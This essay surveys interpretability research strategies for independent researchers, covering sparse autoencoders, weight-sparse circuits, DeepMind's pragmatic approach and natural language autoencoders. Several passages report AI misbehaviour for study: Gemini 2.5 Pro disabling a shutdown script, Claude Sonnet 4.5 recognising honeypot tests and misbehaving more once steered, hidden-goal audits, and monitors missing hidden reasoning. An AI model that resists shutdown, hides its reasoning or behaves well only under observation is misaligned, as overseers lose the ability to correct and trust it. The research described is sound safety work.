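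Gao compares the results with a well-known 2022 study of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob handed the menu to". The circuit in that study, the set of components responsible for the answer "Ann", had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. It left out the MLPs, the model's other main type of layer. The weight-sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits completely in a day.

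The newer circuits also pass a somewhat harder test. To show that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. If they average over sentences from the task, which all have two names and a gift, the averages contain the information that the sentence is of this kind. The circuit could then pass without the part that detects such sentences. Gao's team avoided this problem by averaging over the whole of the pretraining text.

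But these are new models built to be easy to read, so they aren't fully comparable to GPT-2. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the method will extend to existing models, perhaps by tying a sparse model's representations to an ordinary model's on a narrow range of inputs. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much less readable than the ones in the published circuits.

### Two measures of understanding

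People often defend incremental work by pointing to its clear feedback. Gao replies that ambitious work has good feedback too, and proposes two measures.

Feature quality tests whether an explanation of a feature is right. A researcher writes down when the feature should be active, uses that description to simulate its activations, puts the simulated values into the model and checks how much performance falls. Suppose a latent's explanation is "Korean text", but the latent is also weakly active on Japanese and the model uses that activity. The simulation would miss it, and the model would predict Japanese worse. Loss recovered would not reveal the error, because it is measured with the latent's real activations and doesn't involve an explanation.

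Tests of circuit faithfulness check whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour, and causal scrubbing is the strict version. A researcher states what information each part of the circuit uses, then replaces that part's activations with ones from other inputs that share this information. For example, if a head is supposed to record only which name appears twice, swapping its activations between two sentences that both repeat "Bob" should not change the behaviour. If the behaviour does change, the hypothesis is incomplete.

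Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. The strongest metrics leave plenty of room for improvement, but researchers can't tell from two scores of zero which method came closer to working. The useful feedback comes from the weaker metrics, which are proxies with flaws that Gao expects people to discover.

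Explaining the same behaviour as an earlier paper, but under a stricter test, also looks no more impressive to others. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. Until it does, the problem is worst for people on short grants, who need a result that the next funder can recognise.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh says researchers must commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

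Gao's own programme also includes tool improvement, though with better metrics. Once someone has designed those metrics, the plan is to optimise against them until there is an "interpretable GPT-1".

### Whether understanding carries over

Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's, and Gao expects deep understanding to carry over to them better than tricks. Someone who fixes a program by toggling settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Knowing the cause would let them predict which changes will matter. Gao also compares ordinary experiments on a model to print statements, which each reveal a little about a program, and mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once.

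These are analogies from software, and the record in interpretability is mixed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team observes that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well, but cites superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures. This is a point in favour of conceptual work, since the idea has outlasted several versions of the tool that people built on it.

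### Which bets one person can make

| Bet | What it could explain that an SAE doesn't | A first experiment for one person | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature manifolds | How the values of a feature relate, as Monday does to Tuesday | Look for curves among the latents of a released SAE | Showing that the model uses the curve |
| Parameter decomposition | What the weights do | Recover known mechanisms from a toy network | Knowing whether an answer is right in a real model |
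| Singular learning theory | Why training reached this solution | Estimate λ at checkpoints of a small network | Real networks fit the theory's assumptions poorly |
| Sparse circuits | How a behaviour arises step by step | Explain one behaviour of a tiny model | A capable sparse model needs training from scratch |

One person can start on any of these with a gaming GPU. Feature manifolds are probably the easiest, because the models and SAEs are already public and the first experiments need no training. Tiny models need even less compute. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 forum post, describes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet explained. One commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wants the field to understand one-layer models completely before moving to two layers and then four.

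Training large weight-sparse language models is better left to a laboratory. An independent researcher could instead test whether a method that needs less compute finds similar circuits. Gao suggests that methods like Jacobian SAEs, which also make the connections between latents sparse, might find such circuits without training a new model.

These projects differ more in the skills they require than in their computing costs. A beginner needs a good deal of mathematics to judge whether an SLT estimate means anything, while someone who can already train an SAE has most of the skills needed for a manifold project.

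### One independent bet in detail

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) is a fair example of what an independent researcher can do with a conceptual bet and one RTX 3090. Claflin hypothesizes that a network's activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine, in the same space. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. On this view, some neurons are polysemantic because they compute relationships between concepts, not just because the network has too few neurons to give each concept its own.

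Claflin tested the idea on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The starting point was a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents. Claflin added two further routes from the latents to the reconstruction, one linear and one that responds to pairs. For each output of the pair route, every latent i has a strength fᵢ and a learned number vᵢ, and the route computes

½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²]

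If two latents are active at strength 1 with learned numbers 2 and 3, this gives ½(25 − 13) = 6, which is 2 × 3. If only one is active, it gives zero, so the term measures only interactions between latents.

The new parts produced large gains by the usual scores. Training all three parts together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162, or about 41%, and cut the excess disturbance to the model's predictions by about half. Adding the new parts to an already trained SAE helped less, reducing the error by 23%.

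The results are much weaker evidence for the hypothesis. The linear route alone cut the disturbance by 50.9%, the pair route alone by 8.6%, and the two together by 51.9%, so pairs of features added one percentage point to the linear route's reduction. Claflin notes this overlap and suggests that most of the computation may be simple.

The linear route's gain is hard to interpret because an SAE's decoder is already a linear function of the latents, and the sum of two linear functions is also linear. If both routes receive the same latents, the second adds nothing that the decoder couldn't already express, so the gain must come from training. If the second route receives more latents than the decoder, the comparison isn't at equal sparsity. The new parts also make up about a third of the joint model's parameters, so the joint model was roughly 50% larger than the SAE it outperformed.

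Claflin also ran a behavioural test with text that was formal or informal and emotional or neutral. A second SAE, trained inside the pair route, produced 7,500 further latents, and Claflin selected one that responded strongly to these differences. Forcing it to high and low values changed the model's preference for words such as "devastated" and "whatever", and the change depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). A comparison latent showed no such effect. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but it rests on one selected latent and a modest p-value, and the passages that most activated the second SAE's latents contained mainly the word "that" and closing brackets.

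AAAI, a large AI conference, published the paper in its 2026 proceedings, and the code is public. The most useful next step would be to train an ordinary SAE as a control, on the same text and with the same number of parameters and active latents. This would show how much of the 41% depends on the new idea, and it could run on the same card. A conceptual bet judged on the SAE frontier needs the same careful baselines as a tool improvement, and here those baselines matter more than the theory.

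### Whether anyone can plan a discovery

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks that choosing projects by their likely contribution to making advanced AI go well steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin couldn't have forecast how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. Ngo was commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the DeepMind team recommends choosing projects this way. He also complained of a "marginalist mindset" across much of AI safety, where people look for small reductions in risk and no longer try to solve the underlying problem.

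Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, answered that nearly all progress comes from marginal work, so anyone who thinks such work could succeed should generally prefer it. Shah also wanted Ngo to acknowledge that many people believe small steps can reduce the risk substantially.

Ngo then conceded that "marginalist" was a poor word because it combined two complaints, one about work whose benefits are mainly political and another about engineering meant to make models safer without a principled account of why it works. Ngo wanted more science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Ngo also clarified that the harshest remarks weren't mainly about the DeepMind team. Shah restated the original claim with "engineering-type" in place of "marginalist", and pointed out that the term now covered much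 of what most people call science.

By this stage, Shah and Ngo disagreed less about curiosity than about how close the world is to success. Shah thinks of the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. An improvement that raises the chance from 50% to 62% near the middle of the curve would raise it only from about 0.7% to 1.1% at the far low end. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below half, which seems to place the world near the part of the curve where ordinary improvements help. Shah found that hard to reconcile with Ngo's deep doubts about engineering. Ngo had argued earlier that engineering can also do harm, so relying on it means relying on luck.

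Another commenter asked whether curiosity had caused the problem by driving AI research. Ngo replied that the field's early researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers set this aside to optimise for more legible metrics. This resembles the complaint about SAE frontiers, though Ngo admitted that it's easy to fit such a story to events afterwards.

*What just happened?*, a later post that extends the criticism to alignment research as a whole, warns that people can find a marginal benefit in almost any project because the future could go in so many ways. That is true, but researchers can also defend almost any curiosity-driven project by citing Darwin. The DeepMind team accepted that undirected science might produce the largest breakthroughs, but still wanted more people to do practical work because it expected researchers to choose the science anyway,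 for enjoyment. Ngo's argument gives someone choosing between two projects a good reason not to reject a bet merely because its use is unclear, but it doesn't help them judge which of these bets are good.

### If full understanding is out of reach

Many people doubt that Gao's goal is achievable. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, said that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who defends interpretability, describes a related worry that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them may become too complex to be useful.

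The first commenter under Gao's essay questioned what it would mean to understand a model fully. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, the commenter argued, no person can hold that much detail. If the person may look things up for each question, they still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again requires all the detail. And if good approximate arguments are enough, the commenter wondered why anyone should call the project ambitious.

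Self-repair, where later parts of a network compensate for a missing one, complicates even approximate arguments. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and when a researcher removes it, another head contributes 2 more. The measured effect is 1, so the researcher will underrate the head by two-thirds. A mathematician in the same thread also raised the possibility that every small region of the data might have its own good explanation even though no single explanation covers the whole.

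Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible but thinks the potential benefits justify trying. A more modest answer is that a bet can produce useful ideas long before anyone reaches the final goal, as superposition did. But much of the promised benefit came from understanding everything. A monitor based on partial understanding could miss a model that hides its reasoning in the part that nobody has explained. Another commenter still expects that ambitious methods could eventually achieve more than practical ones, since they may be harder for a model to evade and would let people correct a fault at its source. However, that commenter counted an approach as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, which is too long a timescale to help someone with a six-month grant.

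The other serious problem is the time scale. A bet without a test can drift for years, because a researcher can take each disappointing result to mean only that the theory needs more work. DeepMind's team recommends strict time limits on exploration. A researcher can also choose a setting where failure would be obvious. Anthropic's work on single-feature neurons failed in this way, and the team moved on. Parameter decomposition can fail just as clearly on a toy network whose mechanisms are known.

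Even well-chosen bets usually fail, which is harder on individual researchers than on the field. If twenty people each make an independent bet with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, which may make all twenty attempts worthwhile for the field. But each person still has a 95% chance of ending the grant without the result they wanted. Sensible bets for an individual are therefore ones that would yield something worth publishing even if they failed, such as a clear demonstration that a proposed mechanism doesn't appear in a network where the theory predicts it.

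## The case for judging both by practical tasks

A researcher can start with a practical problem instead of a tool or a theory, and use whatever solves it, whether an old tool, an improved one or a new idea. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, after dropping its earlier aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to turn out well for the world, and it wants research that produces useful results within about ten years. It would judge both tool improvements and conceptual bets by whether they help with a task on today's models.

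### From a distant goal to a task that can go wrong

The team begins with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate step towards the final goal, such as the ability to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. Nobody can test that ability yet because the systems don't exist, so the researcher chooses a proxy task on a current model. For example, one group could train a model to pursue a secret goal, and a second group could try to find the goal without being told what it is. To check a proxy task, the researcher imagines succeeding at it. If success wouldn't convince them that they were closer to the North Star, they need a different task.

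The researcher then tries the simplest methods: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes (linear classifiers that detect a property from activations), and steering (adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations as it runs). Designing a new method is worthwhile only when these fail.

The team followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers could explain this apparent self-preservation without looking at activations. The model's reasoning showed that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

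Researchers can still follow their curiosity in this programme, but with a deadline. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a line of research is working, and steps back every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the deadline, the researcher looks for a task that the new insight helps with. If there isn't one, they can extend the deadline once and should then move on. The task can be as small as predicting the effect of an intervention, as long as the effect matters outside interpretability. For example, if a researcher thinks a direction in the model's activations represents being tested, showing that steering with it changes how often the model blackmails someone is stronger evidence than listing passages where it is active.

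In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar case to academics. They think the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods, and their checklist includes beating prompting and fine-tuning across random seeds. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer flag them as not actionable enough. Like the DeepMind team, Orgad and colleagues still want some people to do exploratory work.

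### The team's verdict on its own SAEs

Gated and JumpReLU SAEs came from DeepMind, whose interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAE research. The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable description of any activation. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had better SAEs but felt it had learned little about whether that hope was realistic. Looking back, the team thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on proxy tasks instead of the sparsity-reconstruction frontier.

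Nobody knew how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. An error of zero would be wonderful, but it seems out of reach. If an SAE goes from recovering 96% of the loss to recovering 97%, a researcher still can't tell whether it is good enough to reveal a hidden goal, or how much more it would have to improve. The team doesn't count lower error as a proxy task because it can't name a North Star that lower error would bring closer.

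Practical tasks were more informative, even when the results were disappointing. The team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. This was mostly false, including in the team's own experiment on detecting harmful intent. SAEs also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from models. But they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that track whether a model knows facts about a named person or thing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said the results depended on whether the researcher already knew which concept they wanted. When they did, SAEs did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes".

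The team cut back its SAE research because the results didn't seem to justify so much of the field's effort, though it still considers SAEs useful. The team made this judgement in hindsight, and it may be a little harsh on the early work, since nobody could have tested SAEs on tasks before building some that worked. But plain ReLU SAEs existed before any of the 2024 designs, and they would probably have been enough to start testing.

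The verdict also doesn't rule out better SAEs. The team is still enthusiastic about SAE research that aims, for example, to find evidence that a model is scheming, although it warns that many people already work on this. It would equally welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it did better on an important task.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. One test used honeypots, invented scenarios in which a model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence, and apparently get away with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 of these prompts, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It made the result hard to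 interpret, since the model might have behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested with steering vectors. To make the simplest kind, they ran the model on two short prompts, one about a test or fictional scenario and one about a real situation, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the real one. The difference is (2, 0). Subtracting it from a later activation of (4, 5) gives (2, 5), which reduces whatever the first number represents and leaves the second unchanged.

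They tried four vectors of this kind and ten SAE latents, and all fourteen made the model mention tests less often. The most effective vectors raised misaligned actions from 0% to 8% or 9%, while most of the others raised them to between 1% and 5%, or not at all. As a control, they steered with ten random SAE latents. These reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the rise didn't come merely from disturbing the model. The effect was weaker on other tests.

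| Test | How often the unaltered model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions before steering | Highest rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% is an uncertain estimate of the model's real rate of misbehaviour, though people often quote it as the rate itself. Eight misaligned responses out of 100 are consistent with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%, and this was one of the highest results among fourteen vectors, so luck may have raised it. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning, or suppressed some of its ethical behaviour along with its awareness. Anthropic couldn't rule out the second possibility. It concluded that the good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, and noted that even the steered model did no worse than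 the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

For the DeepMind team, the example shows how far a simple method can go. A vector from one pair of prompts worked, and SAEs didn't beat it despite years of effort and the hope that they would find cleaner directions. Nobody needed a full account of how the model recognises tests. This is good evidence for trying the simple method first, but weaker evidence that SAEs added nothing, because Anthropic scaled the two kinds of vector differently and so the comparison wasn't controlled. In a second experiment, where another model acted as auditor over many turns, one of the two vectors that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour was an SAE latent for "fake or suspicious content". Researchers had noticed that latent because it became more active on alignment tests as training went on, and Nanda thinks SAEs are good for this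 kind of discovery.

Anthropic ran this type of experiment again for a later model. By June 2026, it had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Advice for people outside laboratories

Outsiders can't steer an unreleased Claude model, but the DeepMind team thinks its approach suits them well because simple techniques need less computing power and engineering. New problems keep appearing, and often nobody has properly tried the standard methods on them. Finding out which methods work is a contribution, so a newcomer doesn't have to invent anything. In December 2025 the team thought it was much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs. The neglected problems are probably different a year later, so a researcher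 has to look for them again.

People early in their careers can pick a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and then revise it. More experienced researchers sometimes do without one. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to follow curiosity and use tasks only as a final check. One MATS project under Lindsey spent a month or two exploring what a model's "assistant" character is before finding anything concrete, and it might have produced nothing if it had started with a task. The DeepMind team attributes this success partly to early access to new models, which makes a lucky find more likely. It doesn't expect most readers to have that advantage.

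Two other MATS projects are closer to what an individual could do. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all its training examples, without changing the examples. They kept that task throughout, abandoned several methods that failed, and eventually succeeded by removing unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the second project, which was similar to Anthropic's. The researchers trained their own models to behave differently under evaluation.

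The team considers toy networks and tiny language models, including the smallest GPT-2, a weaker setting. They differ so much from the most capable models that a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that exists nowhere else. Models with artificially trained behaviour carry some of the same risk, although the team likes ones that reproduce a specific safety problem. The team doesn't rule out work on tiny models, but expects it to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task. Orgad and colleagues value simple settings as controlled testbeds, but also warn that the findings may not transfer.

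This advice is awkward for someone working on parameter decomposition, whose clearest tests use toy networks. A reasonable compromise is to reject methods that fail on toy networks and to treat success only as a reason to test a method on a larger network.

### Can a proxy task mislead people too?

People can overfit to a proxy task, as they can to loss recovered. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark include an admission, the detector scores 95% but would miss every lie from a model that didn't write down its plans. The hidden-goal exercise had a milder version of the problem. The investigators could search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to clever text searches.

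The team's answer is for researchers to keep trying to disprove their own results, by asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal and by testing on different data. This is easier when researchers have a specific goal beyond lowering reconstruction error. If they want to catch strategic deception, for example, they can work out what a false success would look like and build a test for it.

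A task might also stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. The team recommends regular checks, but doesn't say how often to do them or what to look for. Its main example shows the danger, because Anthropic's alignment tests were themselves a proxy for how Claude behaves in real use. The researchers had a strong hint that something was wrong because the model kept mentioning the tests. A model that recognised the tests without saying so would have scored the same 0%, with no warning. One precaution is to keep a second, independent measure and to investigate any score that suddenly becomes perfect. A six-month grant leaves little time for a good task to stop tracking its goal, so the more likely mistake is to choose a task that never tracked it.

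Yogesh makes a different objection, that judging research by baselines selects against understanding. A project that studies a model's internals takes more resources than one that only changes the prompt, but the two compete on the same metric. Over time, only projects that beat the baseline survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh calls understanding and intervention two scoreboards, and expects the intervention scoreboard to replace the other whenever people try to keep both.

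The DeepMind team's framework contains a partial reply. It distinguishes between projects that offer a better method, which must beat the baselines, and projects that offer understanding, which need only make surprising predictions that come true. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, for example, found that a reasoning model differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as ones that begin with "Wait" and reconsider an earlier step. They guessed that the base model could already reconsider its steps but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project didn't have to beat a rival method, because the result supported a claim about what training had changed.

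That answers Yogesh in principle, but it works in practice only if funders and reviewers respect the distinction. A graph showing that a method beats a baseline is easier to judge than a prediction whose difficulty the reader has to estimate, so Yogesh's worry about which work survives seems justified even if the framework is sound.

### Training a model to do the explaining

Some researchers want to avoid choosing between understanding and usefulness by training one model to explain another. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that predictions of a model's behaviour from its activations can be checked, and that a second model that predicts well must have learned something true about the first model's internals. More data and computing power should then produce better explanations, without a person having to work out each mechanism.

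Their system has two parts. An encoder reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each token. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, receives only those concepts. In training, Llama reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder summarises its activations on the last 16, and the decoder has to predict the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions. A person can inspect the list of concepts behind any answer.

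In one test, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers that it didn't know and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method. The trained decoder was much better at reporting the hint, but it did best without the 16-concept limit, which makes its answers easy to check. On one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful help), removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success at recognising what was happening.

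An explainer can also pass tests like these by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and then answering from that text, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes. Anyone who read the prompt about prime numbers could have reported the shortcut, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the decoder read anything about Llama's own reasoning. That paper concerns activation oracles, which answer questions about activations without passing through a list of concepts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that adding more varied training data consistently improved them.

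Huang and colleagues used 72 million tokens for their main system. A rough count of the arithmetic suggests this took only about ten hours on an H100, or some $30 at November's prices, excluding failed runs, the labelling of 32,768 concepts and the fees for a commercial model to grade answers. More data may not help much, since the concepts' interpretability levelled off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active latents overtook the system on interpretability, and an SAE also found more directly relevant concepts when the researchers planted an idea in Llama's activations. The system uses the TopK function and adapts a method for reviving unused latents from OpenAI's SAE work, so earlier improvements to tools were useful here too.

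Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list of concepts with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation h in a passage of text z, and a second, shortened copy to turn the text back into an activation ĥ(z). Both try to minimise

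||h − ĥ(z)||²

Both copies start by practising on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, their reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variation in activations. The first copy then learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction, and the second learns by ordinary regression. Full training raises the variation explained to between 60% and 80%.

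NLAs have already been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages, and the NLA explanations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts, but not the answers, had been translated into English. In a version of the hidden-goal exercise, AI agents with NLAs beat agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data that had made a text search possible.

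But NLAs are trained on reconstruction error, the same kind of score that the DeepMind team stopped trusting for SAEs, and it can mislead here too. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers replaced Claude's summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their evaluations improved early in training, but long training could make some auditing results worse.

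Even ordinary NLAs make up details, such as naming a king the text never mentioned, though they usually get the theme right. Their claims about evaluation awareness are especially hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that NLAs report it more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often on tests rewritten to be more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the activations recorded only that the prompt looked artificial, even if the model held no belief about being tested.

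Anthropic has released its training code and finished NLAs for several open models, so an individual can study NLAs without a laboratory's budget. Testing them may be a better project than training another one. In a useful test, the researcher would ask about something that affects the model's answer but that nobody could work out from the prompt, and would give a second model only the prompt, as a baseline.

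## Whether a better frontier means better results on practical tasks

Three studies in 2025 tested whether SAEs that score better on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier are also more useful in practice. They provide strong evidence that gains on the frontier don't predict gains in usefulness, but weaker evidence that SAEs aren't useful. People often treat these conclusions as one, but SAEs could be useful for some purpose even if all the tuning in 2024 didn't make them better at it, and tuning could steadily improve SAEs that still perform worse than a simpler method.

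### Eight tests instead of one

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained their 200 SAEs on identical data so they could directly compare seven designs: plain ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty during training) and Matryoshka, a newer design that behaved differently from the rest. Dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to about 1,000. The team scored the SAEs on eight metrics, one of which was the familiar frontier.

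| Metric | What it tests | Matryoshka best at L0s of 40 to 200? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts well when it runs on the reconstruction | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it is active | No |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else | No |
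| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent matches a known concept, such as positive sentiment | Yes |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent has gaps that more specific latents fill | Yes |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan but leave its people speaking French | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | Yes |
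| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Yes |

Spurious correlation removal is a typical example. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise nurses from biographies in which every nurse is a woman, so it partly detects gender instead of profession. Researchers find the 20 SAE latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If the SAE spreads gender over 200 latents, zeroing 20 of them won't help much.

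At L0s below 100 on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK did best on the frontier, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. This order was a poor guide to how the newer designs ranked on other metrics. Matryoshka did best on five of the other seven, and p-annealing beat Gated on absorption but lost to it on loss recovered. The frontier was good enough to rule out ReLU, the oldest design, which every other design also beat on absorption and the next three tests in the table.

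The mismatch also appeared within single designs. When the team enlarged dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations. A researcher with a TopK SAE could therefore improve the frontier by training a larger dictionary, yet make concepts harder to separate.

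### A flaw that improves the score

Feature absorption helps explain how a worse SAE can score better. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "Lily" implies "female name". For the grant-funded work in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima trained SAEs of several sizes on a tiny model of children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest matching latent often didn't activate on "Lily" and "Sue", because those names had their own latents. Anyone who used that latent to find text about girls would miss many sentences about Lily.

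Let p be the direction for "female name" and c the direction for whatever distinguishes Lily from other girls. They are perpendicular unit vectors. The model's activation is p for Mary and p + c for Lily. A faithful dictionary has latents p and c, so it needs one active latent for Mary and two for Lily. An absorbing dictionary has latents p and p + c, so it needs only one for either name. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If a fifth of the female names are Lily, the average L0 on those names is 1.2 for the faithful dictionary and 1 for the absorbing one, so the absorbing dictionary dominates.

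Nabeshima concluded that any method that removes absorption will probably look worse on the frontier. The remedy was to make the general latents work without help from the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in order and reconstructs the activations several times, using a longer initial stretch of the list each time. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the loss as

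L(x) = Σ ||x − x̂_m||² + α L_aux, summed over each m in M

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, M is the list of lengths, and L_aux is a standard extra term that revives unused latents. In the main experiment, M had five lengths, from 2,048 to the full 65,536.

In the example, let p be the first latent and M contain the lengths 1 and 2. On Lily, the faithful dictionary's first latent reconstructs p but misses c, giving a squared error of 1. The absorbing dictionary's first latent is inactive, so the squared error is ||p + c||², or 2. With both latents available, neither dictionary has any error. The totals are 1 and 2, so training now favours the faithful dictionary unless the pressure for sparsity outweighs that difference.

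On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK SAEs. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues trained ordinary probes to recognise a word's first letter, then looked for words where the SAE's main latent for that letter failed to detect it and more specific latents did so instead. The absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK SAEs also needed three latents on average to represent a letter, compared with one for Matryoshka SAEs. The nested reconstructions in Matryoshka SAEs lengthened training by about 50%.

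In SAEBench, the Matryoshka advantage at removing spurious correlations disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of concepts such as professions. A researcher who tested the idea only on a small model to save money might have dropped it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss also doesn't guarantee that another training run will produce the same features.

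Artificial data give further evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* packed 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, into 100 dimensions and trained four designs at the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. Nobody could have picked the best design from the reconstruction scores. Matryoshka's poor result isn't surprising, since the features occurred independently, with no hierarchy for its nested loss to protect.

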